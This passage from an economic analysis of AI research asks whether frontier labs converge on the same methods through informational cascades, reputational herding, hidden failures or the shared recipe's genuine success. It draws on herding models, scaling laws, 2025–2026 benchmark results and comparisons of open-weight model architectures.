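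It can be harmful for the best-informed lab to choose first, even if its advantage is small. If the first lab's experiments are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second lab defers to the first, and so do all the others, so they are all wrong 29% of the time. If the first lab's experiments are instead right 69% of the time, the second lab acts on its own result, and the chance of a cascade on the wrong approach falls to about 20%.

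Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently developed the idea and illustrated it with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. They all start out knowing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine then get private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels out the first's, so that person falls back on the 51% and picks A, and everyone else follows. If the second person had chosen B, the rest would have too. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's choice does to later choosers a "herd externality".

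In Banerjee's main model, there are countless options and only one works. If half of the people have a lead and 70% of leads are right, there is an 18% chance that nobody tries the option that works, however many people take part. If they all chose without seeing each other's choices, a large enough group would almost certainly include someone who found it. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if the first few people choose without seeing what the others chose. This suggests that a little secrecy about which approach each AI lab is trying could help.

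Cascades also occur in the laboratory. In a 1997 experiment by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time, and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which they were possible. In the other rounds, somebody went against the earlier guesses, so people don't copy quite as readily as the theory predicts.

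### Why cascades break easily

A cascade doesn't get stronger as it grows, unlike the lock-in in Arthur's model. Fifty labs working on A provide no more evidence than the first two did, and after those two, A had a 75% chance of being right.

Suppose a university then publishes a test that favours B and is right only 60% of the time. A's chance falls to 67%, which is low enough for a lab to choose B if its own experiment also favours B. Labs start acting on their own evidence again, and the cascade ends.

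Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible example of herding in a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) note that many new technologies have attracted massive investment that ended in severe downturns. Herding could explain some of these reversals, though investors may also have been too optimistic.

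Even rare public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely. When private signals are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade. With an average of one public signal among those 1,000 choices, the chance rises to 86%, and with an average of ten it rises to 98%.

Labs and universities publish results much more often than that, so a mistaken cascade in AI should not last long. However, once every lab is working on A, most new results will be about A. They may show that A is doing badly, but they can't show that B would do better unless somebody is still working on B.

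Competition also makes cascades less likely. Suppose there are three labs, and those that choose the right approach split a prize of 100 equally. If the first lab chooses A and the second lab's experiment favours B, the second no longer flips a coin. It chooses B, because it would rather have B to itself. So if the first two labs both choose A, the third knows that both of their experiments favoured A. Even if its own experiment favours B, it thinks A is 70% likely to be right. But it expects only 23 from choosing A, because it would split the prize three ways, and 30 from choosing B alone, so it chooses B.

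The third lab would copy the others if a shared success earned it more than about 43% of what it would earn by succeeding alone. Cascades are therefore more likely in a market with room for several winners, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that AI is such a market. Banerjee finds that a larger reward for being first reduces herding but may not end it, because people can still ignore their own evidence when enough others have made the same choice.

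### What labs can see of one another

Labs see their rivals' released models, test scores, prices and hires, but they rarely see failed training runs, small experiments or how a rival divides its computing power between methods. A released model is more informative than the bare choices that people observe in cascade models, because competitors can test it and judge how well the method worked. Hiring is closer to a bare choice, because if a lab recruits ten specialists in reinforcement learning, its rivals learn what it is trying but not whether it works.

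A model's price is hard to interpret because a cheap model may come from an efficient method or be sold at a loss. According to Romano's *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, cascades rarely occur in asset markets where prices continually adjust to what traders reveal and traders can vary how much they invest. AI labs have no price that combines everyone's private evidence about a research method, because nobody trades shares in a method and a lab's valuation reflects its whole business.

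Labs can vary how much they invest in a strategy. Banerjee suggests that this makes herding less likely, because the size of an investment shows how confident the investor is. A lab with doubts about the shared recipe could put 70% of its computing power into it instead of 95%. But if its rivals see only a conventional product, they will not know about those doubts and may assume the lab is as committed as everyone else.

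### Why failing together costs less

A research manager may also copy others to protect their reputation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes ignore substantial private information and imitate other managers' investments. Such imitation is bad for society but can be sensible for the managers, because they care what employers think of their ability. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame".

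For example, suppose half of all research managers are able, and neither they nor their investors know which half. Able managers all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the others see random noise. Two managers decide in turn whether to back a project. If each follows their own evidence, investors will afterwards judge the second manager as follows.

| Second manager's decision | Chance of being able if both decided alike | Chance of being able if they decided differently |
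|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Able managers see the same evidence, so if two managers disagree, at least one of them isn't able. Being wrong alone therefore hurts a manager's reputation much more than being wrong along with others.

Now suppose the project earns 100 if it works and loses 150 if it fails. The first manager has favourable evidence, which makes success 65% likely, and backs the project. The second manager has unfavourable evidence, which brings the chance back to 50%, so a second investment would lose 25 on average. If the second manager refuses, investors will on average see a 33% chance that this manager is able. If the second manager copies the first, they will see at least a 50% chance, even if they expect copying and learn nothing from it. The second manager therefore backs the project, even though the company loses money on average.

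*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that this usually doesn't require able managers to make similar mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. A manager who wants to look well informed will choose the option most likely to prove right, and the first manager's choice is often sufficient to determine which option that is. If the project in the example had a 55% chance of success after conflicting evidence, a manager concerned only with being right would back it, even though it would lose 12.5 on average.

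In AI, this argument applies best to hired research heads and fund managers whose careers depend on other people's opinion of them. If scaling stops working for everyone, a research head who bet on it can point out that rivals made the same mistake. It would be harder to justify having spent the same money on an alternative that failed while rivals prospered. Zuckerberg's overhaul of Meta's AI team after Llama 4 fits the idea that people are penalized for failing while rivals succeed, but Llama 4 used the shared recipe, so the overhaul doesn't show a penalty for unusual research.

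Founders have different incentives because they own part of the company and gain a lot if an unusual bet succeeds. Being different may also help them raise money, since an investor who already owns shares in a leading lab has little use for a weaker copy of it. Reputation is therefore more likely to make established labs similar than to discourage new ones from trying a different approach.

### Hidden dead ends

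Labs also learn little from each other's failures. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that can each work on a risky project or a safe one. The risky project has a larger expected payoff but may be a dead end. The first firm to succeed at a project takes its only prize. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which project the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end. One firm makes discoveries faster than the other, and a firm that leaves a project can't return to it.

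A planner would put both firms on the risky project until one of them got a result, announce the result, and then move both to the safe project. Splitting the firms between the projects is never best, because two firms finish the more valuable project sooner than one would. In this model, similar research is a problem only when the firms don't share what they find.

Competing firms also both start on the risky project, but a firm that finds a dead end switches to the safe project without telling its rival, to get a head start. Akcigit and Liu give an example that uses figures from the drug industry. When the slower firm finds the dead end, the safe project is worth about $11 million to it if it keeps quiet, and about $7 million if it discloses the dead end and has to race its rival from the beginning. If it keeps quiet, the faster firm continues working on a project that can't succeed.

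A firm that hasn't found anything also has to interpret its rival's silence. The rival may still be working on the risky project, or it may have found a dead end and left. If the project's initial chance of being good is μ and the rival makes discoveries at a rate of λ a month, the chance after t months of silence is

μ/(1 + (1 − μ)λt).

In the example, the project starts with a one in six chance of being good, and the faster firm's λ is 0.065. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm puts the chance at less than 6% and gives up, even if the project is good and its rival just hasn't finished.

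Dead-end duplication and early switching together raise the two firms' combined research time per successful risky drug from an average of 11 years to 14.9, and the cost from $382 million to $499 million. The firms lose about 12% of the best possible value even if the safe project's net return is only $1, because a firm that discloses a dead end gains nothing and may lose that dollar. Almost all of this loss comes from repeating dead ends. This estimate covers only the firms' payoffs, and Akcigit and Liu warn that early switching matters much more once consumers are included.

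Their solution is to have a firm pay its rival a fee, through a mediator, when the rival proves that it has found a dead end. If the safe project's net return is $10 million, fees of $4.7 million for the slower firm and $1.8 million for the faster one are enough to make both disclose at once, which recovers about $22 million in value. They don't present this as a practical scheme, because the right fees depend on the details of the model.

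AI labs have a similar reason to keep quiet about failures. A lab that spends months on a new architecture that doesn't work gains nothing by telling competitors, who might otherwise waste months on it too. If several labs try alternatives, fail and return to the shared recipe without saying so, their research will look less varied from outside than it was. Other labs may also give up on an alternative because nobody has announced a success with it.

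But a failure in AI is often less conclusive than the dead ends in the model. A method may fail because the neural network was too small, the settings were wrong or the software was slow, and a second lab might get it to work. Sutskever still expected grading unfinished reasoning to work despite DeepSeek's difficulties, so another attempt would not necessarily be wasted. Researchers who change employers can also take knowledge of failures with them. Each firm in the model also knows that its rival started the risky project, whereas an AI lab often can't tell whether its rivals tried a method and failed or never tried it.

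### Whether reasoning RL was a cascade

Reasoning RL is the best recent case to examine, because one lab released a model trained this way and others soon followed. The method's spread may have been a cascade. OpenAI's o1 showed that the method worked, but not that it was the best use of the money. A lab whose own experiments favoured another way of improving reasoning might have dropped that approach after seeing several rivals choose reasoning RL. Each new adopter could have looked like independent confirmation even if it was only copying the others.

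Learning from results explains most of the adoption better than a cascade does. Rivals saw much more than OpenAI's choice, since they could use o1 themselves and compare its scores with those of older models. DeepSeek then published a description of its method and a model that anyone could download. Other labs could try the method on their existing models before spending much on it. Unlike later adopters in a cascade, each lab that got the method to work provided new evidence.

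Labs' decision to keep spending more on reasoning RL at the expense of other research is harder to explain this way. Public results showed how well reasoning RL worked, but very little about methods that nobody had tested at a similar scale. A lab that cut its exploratory research because its rivals seemed to be concentrating on reasoning RL would be copying a choice it had little evidence they had made, since they might have been running the same exploratory work in private.

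Records of the labs' decisions could distinguish the two explanations. If a lab's own experiments favoured another method but its managers chose reasoning RL mainly because other labs had, that would be a cascade. If the managers were persuaded by the lab's own tests of reasoning RL, that would be learning from evidence, even though the lab did the same research as its rivals.

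## The case that labs converge because the shared method works

Labs may also do similar research because each has good evidence that the shared recipe is the best use of its money. By this argument, which predates the recipe, a central planner would concentrate on it too.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

In his influential essay *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge, and "by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal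 tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge.

Sutton's explanation is partly about timing. Building human knowledge into a system improves it right away, and most research projects end before computing power gets much cheaper. Over a slightly longer period, the cost falls so far that methods able to use more computing power overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

Scaling laws estimate how much a language model improves with more computing power. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computing power. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that Kaplan's team had put too much of that increase into larger models and too little into more data, and that model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

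These laws are empirical. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that developers commonly make transformers wider and deeper in proportion, although existing theory can't show that this is the best use of computing power. A lab that abandons the transformer therefore loses forecasts that it can't easily replace with theory, which a planner would count as a real disadvantage.

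### Results since 2025

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a more useful model, so test results are better evidence that the recipe still works. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

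ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 the same month.

The later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% with the Standard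 harness.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems instead of the original 50, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

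| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142.7 (o1, December 2024) | 173.4 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | About 75% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The index rose faster after labs added reasoning RL to pretraining. Defenders of the shared method can reasonably argue from this that a lab can do original research without abandoning it. But the faster rise is also evidence against simply making pretraining larger.

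The shared method has also spread into areas where critics expected it to struggle. Anthropic says that on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The result is self-reported and comes from a simulation, but it fits Sutton's pattern of general methods overtaking specialised ones.

### When concentration is efficient

Dasgupta and Maskin make an exception to the case for spreading research out when there are increasing returns to scale. Suppose a planner has 100 to spend and two independent approaches to choose from. The best choice depends on how fast the chance of success rises with spending.

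| | Chance if one approach gets 50 | Chance if one approach gets 100 | Chance if two approaches get 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | 10% | 40% | 19% |
| Diminishing returns | 30% | 40% | 51% |

When research has increasing returns, a planner should put everything into one approach. AI research may have increasing returns if some abilities appear only in very large models.

Competing labs, however, don't pool their budgets. Increasing returns are a reason to pay for one large training run instead of two small ones, but not for two labs to each pay for their own version of the same large run. Similar research by separate labs is efficient only if one lab's work makes the other's cheaper or better.

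Shared tools can make it better for labs to use the same approach. Every lab that uses transformers benefits from the chips and software already built around them. In the earlier two-approach example, moving one lab to B was worth 15 to society. If building chips and software for B cost more than 15, a planner would leave both labs on A. That cost would matter less if the new tools were useful for many later problems.

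Improvements can also carry over from one lab to another. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind corrected a rule from OpenAI, and any lab training transformers could use the correction. Labs can adopt each other's changes to parts of the transformer, such as how it represents word order. A lab with a very different architecture might not be able to use some of these improvements, but it could still benefit from better data or training tasks.

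In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing power such changes save. Most of the changes they tested cut the computing power needed by less than half. The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. If ten labs each discover an improvement, they may therefore gain much less from sharing their discoveries than the separate results suggest.

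### What customers gain from similar rivals

Even labs that repeat each other's research can benefit customers by competing on price. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra as for Fable 5.2, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims its model beats Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

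Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which it took as a sign of a more competitive market. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold each year. They attribute this to hardware and algorithms as well as economic forces, so competition explains only part of the decline.

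Rivals that use similar methods also confirm each other's findings. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2024. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 141.8 in February and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 in March. Within three and a half months, four companies had built reasoning models that performed at about the same level, using separately trained base models. OpenAI's result was then hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of its data or code.

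Having several suppliers protects customers if one raises its prices, has an outage or withdraws a model. Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1 on the index in November 2025. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, xAI, Meta, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had each released a model that scored higher. Some of the differences were within the margin of error, but customers still had alternatives to Google.

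Two labs can use the same research method and still have unrelated outages. If each lab's service is down 1% of the time and the outages are independent, a customer who can use either will have no service only 0.01% of the time. Outages are more likely to overlap if both labs rent computers from the same company.

These benefits justify some repeated work, but they shrink as more labs join. A second lab ends a monopoly and provides the first confirmation of a result, while an eighth adds little competition or confirmation. A lab using a different method would also provide competition and a backup if its method worked, but a lab using the shared method is more likely to produce a usable model.

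### Why success doesn't settle the question

Nobody knows what the alternatives would have achieved with the same money. If a method receives nearly all the funding, it will probably produce nearly all the progress, even if the next dollar would have been better spent on another method.

Suppose labs spend 95% of their budget on method A and 5% on method B. Progress on each method rises with the square root of spending, and A produces twice as much progress as B for the same spending. A will then produce almost nine times as much progress as B, but an extra dollar would achieve more than twice as much if spent on B rather than A. The best split would be 80% on A and 20% on B.

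However, moving to that split would raise total progress by only about 3%. This supports a modest shift towards alternatives more than it supports the claim that concentration is a disaster. The loss from concentration could be much larger if A were about to stop improving or if B could do something that A never would.

Public benchmarks may also exaggerate gains in general ability. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8.

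Sutton's history also gives the critics some support. In his examples, researchers had mostly favoured the method that lost, and the breakthrough came from "an opposing approach", so funding only the favourite would have delayed it. His argument is about search and learning in general, not just transformers. LeCun's world models learn from large amounts of data, so the bitter lesson is no reason to reject them in favour of language models.

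### Whether alternatives catch up with scale

Defenders reply that researchers have tried many alternatives at small scale, but these have seldom overtaken the transformer when scaled up. Gundlach and colleagues tested this claim directly for one older rival, the LSTM. They trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same error.

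The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the computing power available in 2017 gave a gap of about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as increasing returns to scale, because the transformer's advantage grows with computing power.

The reason lies in the slopes of the two scaling laws. Suppose the transformer's error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, is aC^(−α), where C is computing power. The LSTM's is bC^(−β). The transformer can then match an LSTM trained with computing power C while using less by a factor of

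f(C) = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

The transformer's advantage stays the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with scale if α is larger. For example, if β is 80% of α, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the advantage by about 1.6.

Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made to transformers since 2017 and found that those changes had improved efficiency by about the same factor at every size they tested. The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered much more. At 2023 levels of computing power, they attribute a 352-fold gain in efficiency to that switch and a 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between data and model size, which leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold for the other changes they counted.

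These estimates support both sides. They explain why labs were right to abandon LSTMs and why the disadvantage of an inferior architecture can grow with model size. But they also suggest that the largest gain came from replacing an architecture rather than refining one, which is a good reason to keep looking for the next replacement.

The study supports the claim that the transformer beat its predecessor, but not that it would beat every current alternative. The models it tested were tiny, the largest gains it reports come from extending curves far beyond the experiments, and it left out improved versions of the LSTM.

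*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) presents an alternative to the transformer that improves predictably with size and generally compares well with a GPT-2-like transformer in tests at 1 billion parameters. However, models of equal size may not cost the same to train, and the baseline resembles a model OpenAI released in 2019. Meta released a transformer with 405 billion parameters in 2024, so the new design is still far from the scale at which labs would need it to work.

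How much labs can learn from small tests depends on how often architectures have different scaling slopes. Several earlier studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues found little difference. If that is normal, small tests are enough to identify a weak alternative, and labs are right to drop it. If slopes often differ, an alternative that looks poor at small scale could still win. Suppose it needs four times as much computing power as a transformer at small scale, but this disadvantage halves with every hundredfold increase in scale. It would match the transformer only after a ten-thousandfold increase.

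Tests at several small sizes would help a lab estimate the slopes, but they can mislead even experts. Kaplan's team got the balance between data and model size wrong partly because its models were too small.

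## How similar the labs' methods are

The case for or against more variety depends on how similar the labs' methods already are, which outsiders can only partly check. Anyone can read an open-weight model's architecture from its files, and the lab usually publishes a technical report. Even then, as ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* points out, the process that produced the model mostly stays closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their best models, so any comparison of frontier labs' methods is partly inference.

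### Five open-weight models

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka draws diagrams of new language models from their technical reports and settings files. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, he remarks on how similar in structure the models of 2024 and 2025 still are to GPT-2, from 2019. The table compares five models from 2025 and 2026, using details from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Raschka's gallery of diagrams and the other developers' publications.

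| Model | Attention | Mixture of experts: total and active parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Latent | 671 billion, 37 billion active | GRPO |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (2025) | Grouped-query | 235 billion, 22 billion active | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Compressed | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | GRPO for specialist models, then distillation into one |
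| Solar Open 2, from South Korea (2026) | Three linear layers for each standard one | 250 billion, 15 billion active | Asynchronous, on agent tasks |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Mamba layers mixed with grouped-query | 550 billion, 55 billion active | On many kinds of task |

The models differ most in attention. A standard transformer stores a set of numbers for every token it has read and uses all of them to generate the next one, so long texts take a lot of memory and computation. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several parts of the attention mechanism share stored numbers, and latent attention stores a compressed version for each token. DeepSeek-V4 compresses further by merging neighbouring tokens, and some of its layers merge 128 tokens into a single entry. Linear-attention and Mamba layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their memory use doesn't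 grow with the length of the text.

All five models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so they use only 3% to 10% of their parameters at a time. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major frontier open-weight model released in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer.

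GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek developed. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's training signal is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right ones, and the developer doesn't need a second network to estimate how hard the question was.

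DeepSeek-V4's developers use GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. They then train one model to imitate all the specialists by grading text that the new model writes. Solar Open 2's developers also combine specialists into one model. Their reinforcement learning is asynchronous, so the model can attempt new tasks while training continues on earlier attempts. The engineering differs, but all five models learn from text first and from graded attempts later.

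### Variation within the transformer and departures from it

A model can use a redesigned attention mechanism and still be a transformer. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms on 138 model cards in his gallery. Of these, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative as their main design, 36 use latent attention or a close relative, and six use something else. The counts include several cards from the same family and many small models, so they don't measure how much money goes into each design.

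Hybrid models depart further from the standard design. In 23 of them, linear-attention or similar recurrent layers work alongside ordinary attention, and another nine use Mamba or related layers. Together, these 32 models make up 23% of the gallery. Most come from four developers, with Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Ant Group accounting for 13 of the 23 and Nvidia for six of the nine.

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that updates a hidden summary as it reads each token. It could in principle replace attention, but developers mostly combine the two because a fixed-size summary can lose details that attention could retrieve. Only one model in the gallery, xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers.

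A hybrid can save a lot of memory and computation. Solar Open 2's developers say it handles a million tokens with about a quarter of what a design using only standard attention would need. If the memory and computation needed for long texts became the main obstacle to progress, labs with hybrids would be better placed than labs without them. But a hybrid that is trained to predict text and then trained on graded tasks is as vulnerable as a transformer to a shortage of good text or to tasks that nobody can grade.

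Diffusion language models start with masked or garbled text and improve many positions at once over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. Many of them use a transformer to do this, so a lab can move away from next-token prediction without changing its architecture. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka names diffusion as an alternative but describes transformers as the status quo for state-of-the-art releases.

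Developers have tested some of the more radical departures from the transformer only at a small scale. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), the chief executive of Pathway, which developed the Dragon Hatchling, discusses a model with 150 million parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 10,000 times as many.

Raschka wrote in May 2026 that the basic recipe was still GPT's "decoder-only" transformer with targeted changes. By September, DeepSeek had changed that layout too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network in which the first 20 layers serve as an encoder and the last 20 as a decoder.

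### What is known about the closed labs

Closed labs sometimes release an open model alongside their private ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 4, xAI's Grok 2.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open are all in Raschka's gallery, and all use grouped-query attention. All except Grok 2.5 also combine layers that cover the whole text with layers that cover only a nearby stretch of it and need less compute. This is good evidence that the four companies know and use the same techniques, but weaker evidence about their flagship models, because a company could keep its most unusual ideas out of models rivals can download. Anthropic has no model in the gallery.

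GPT-6 Astra is an example of how hard it is to be sure whether the labs' methods are similar. In September, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer, for part of the model. A looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does about as much computation as a 44-layer model but stores parameters for only 22 layers.

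OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would fit a looped design or a larger number of ordinary layers. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but attributes most of Astra's success to better data and training.

Even if the report is right, OpenAI kept the transformer and used an idea that was available to others. Researchers published the Universal Transformer, an early looped design, in 2018, and Nanbeige4.2-3B came out two months before Astra. Raschka also cites an experiment in which looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation than ordinary ones to reach the same error. A saving of that size is useful, but it comes from improving the method the labs already share.

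Astra also appears to be trained by a conventional method. Raschka says its developers still use reasoning RL, and OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Macs for it. The model receives a task and a screenshot, chooses mouse clicks and key presses, and gets a new screenshot after each action. A grader then decides whether it has succeeded. Solar Open 2's developers built practice tasks in tool use, coding and office work. Labs can therefore use much the same method to teach different skills.

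### Whether AI research has narrowed

Studies of published papers add to these comparisons of what developers built by showing what researchers were working on. The usual starting point is *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020), which analysed the themes of AI preprints. It found that the diversity of themes rose at first, as researchers applied deep learning in a variety of settings, then stagnated and perhaps started to decline.

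Companies' research was narrower than that of universities and the public sector. The companies specialised in language, computer vision, information retrieval and the hardware needed to scale up deep learning, and did less work on health and on ethical and legal questions. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller academic institutions may help preserve the diversity of research. They also speculate that companies' collaborations could steer other researchers towards the dominant methods.

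*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by the sociologist Bernard Koch and colleagues, examined which datasets machine-learning papers used from 2015 to 2020. It found that researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets, and that a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the most popular ones. A shared dataset makes results comparable, but it also favors methods that happen to do well on it.

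Neither study measures how similar AI labs are now, because both cover the years before ChatGPT and reasoning RL. Themes are also an imperfect guide to methods. If half of a field's papers are about language and half about images, and both groups switch to transformers, their methods converge but the split between themes stays at 50–50. A diversity measure that also counts how different the themes are from each other might detect some of the change, because papers in the two groups would start to use the same words.

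Unpublished work is a growing problem for this kind of evidence. If companies keep more of their work secret, paper counts will increasingly reflect universities and the labs that choose to publish. The counts could show methods becoming more diverse while the best-funded labs were converging, or the reverse.

### What keeps the methods alike

Methods spread between labs most clearly through published papers. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which lets a model use only the most relevant earlier tokens, appears on 14 of the gallery's cards. Thirteen of those are for other developers' models, from seven families that include Zhipu AI's GLM, Tencent's Hy4, Moonshot's Kimi and Mistral Large. DeepSeek also uses methods that other researchers published. It trained V4 with an optimiser called Muon and adapted "hyper-connections", which give a network several parallel routes for carrying information from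 layer to layer.

Copying an idea can require a lot of new research. DeepSeek's team found that training often became unstable when they stacked many layers with hyper-connections. If each layer made a signal 10% stronger, 60 layers would make it about 300 times stronger. The team solved this by restricting how each layer can mix the parallel routes that hyper-connections create, so that the mixing can't amplify the overall signal. They tested the change on a model with 27 billion parameters, where it added 6.7% to training time, before using it in V4. The resulting models are more alike than if DeepSeek had ignored the earlier paper on hyper-connections, but the work wasn't duplication because it added knowledge.

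Chips matter less than Hooker's argument about the hardware lottery might suggest. Most developers train on Nvidia's or Google's chips, but using others doesn't guarantee a different method. The start-up Zyphra trained its model ZAYA1-8B on AMD chips and still built a mixture-of-experts transformer, though with its own form of compressed attention. Common hardware may well discourage more radical alternatives, but it leaves room for hybrids such as Nvidia's own Nemotron models, which depart further from the standard design than most models do.

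Shared benchmarks give labs similar goals. DeepSeek compares V4 with OpenAI's and Google's models on public tests of science, general knowledge and programming. A lab that does badly on these tests has to explain why to customers and investors, so labs have reason to collect similar data and train their models on similar tasks, even if the models' architectures differ.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, can also pass abilities between labs. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it released smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation can make two models' answers more alike, which matters for safety, but it is less likely to make their designs alike because the models don't need to share an architecture.

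Employees can take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the original transformer paper and left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and a team of his researchers, according to The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, and he then co-led its Gemini models. In June 2026 he left Google again to join OpenAI. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead its research on architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

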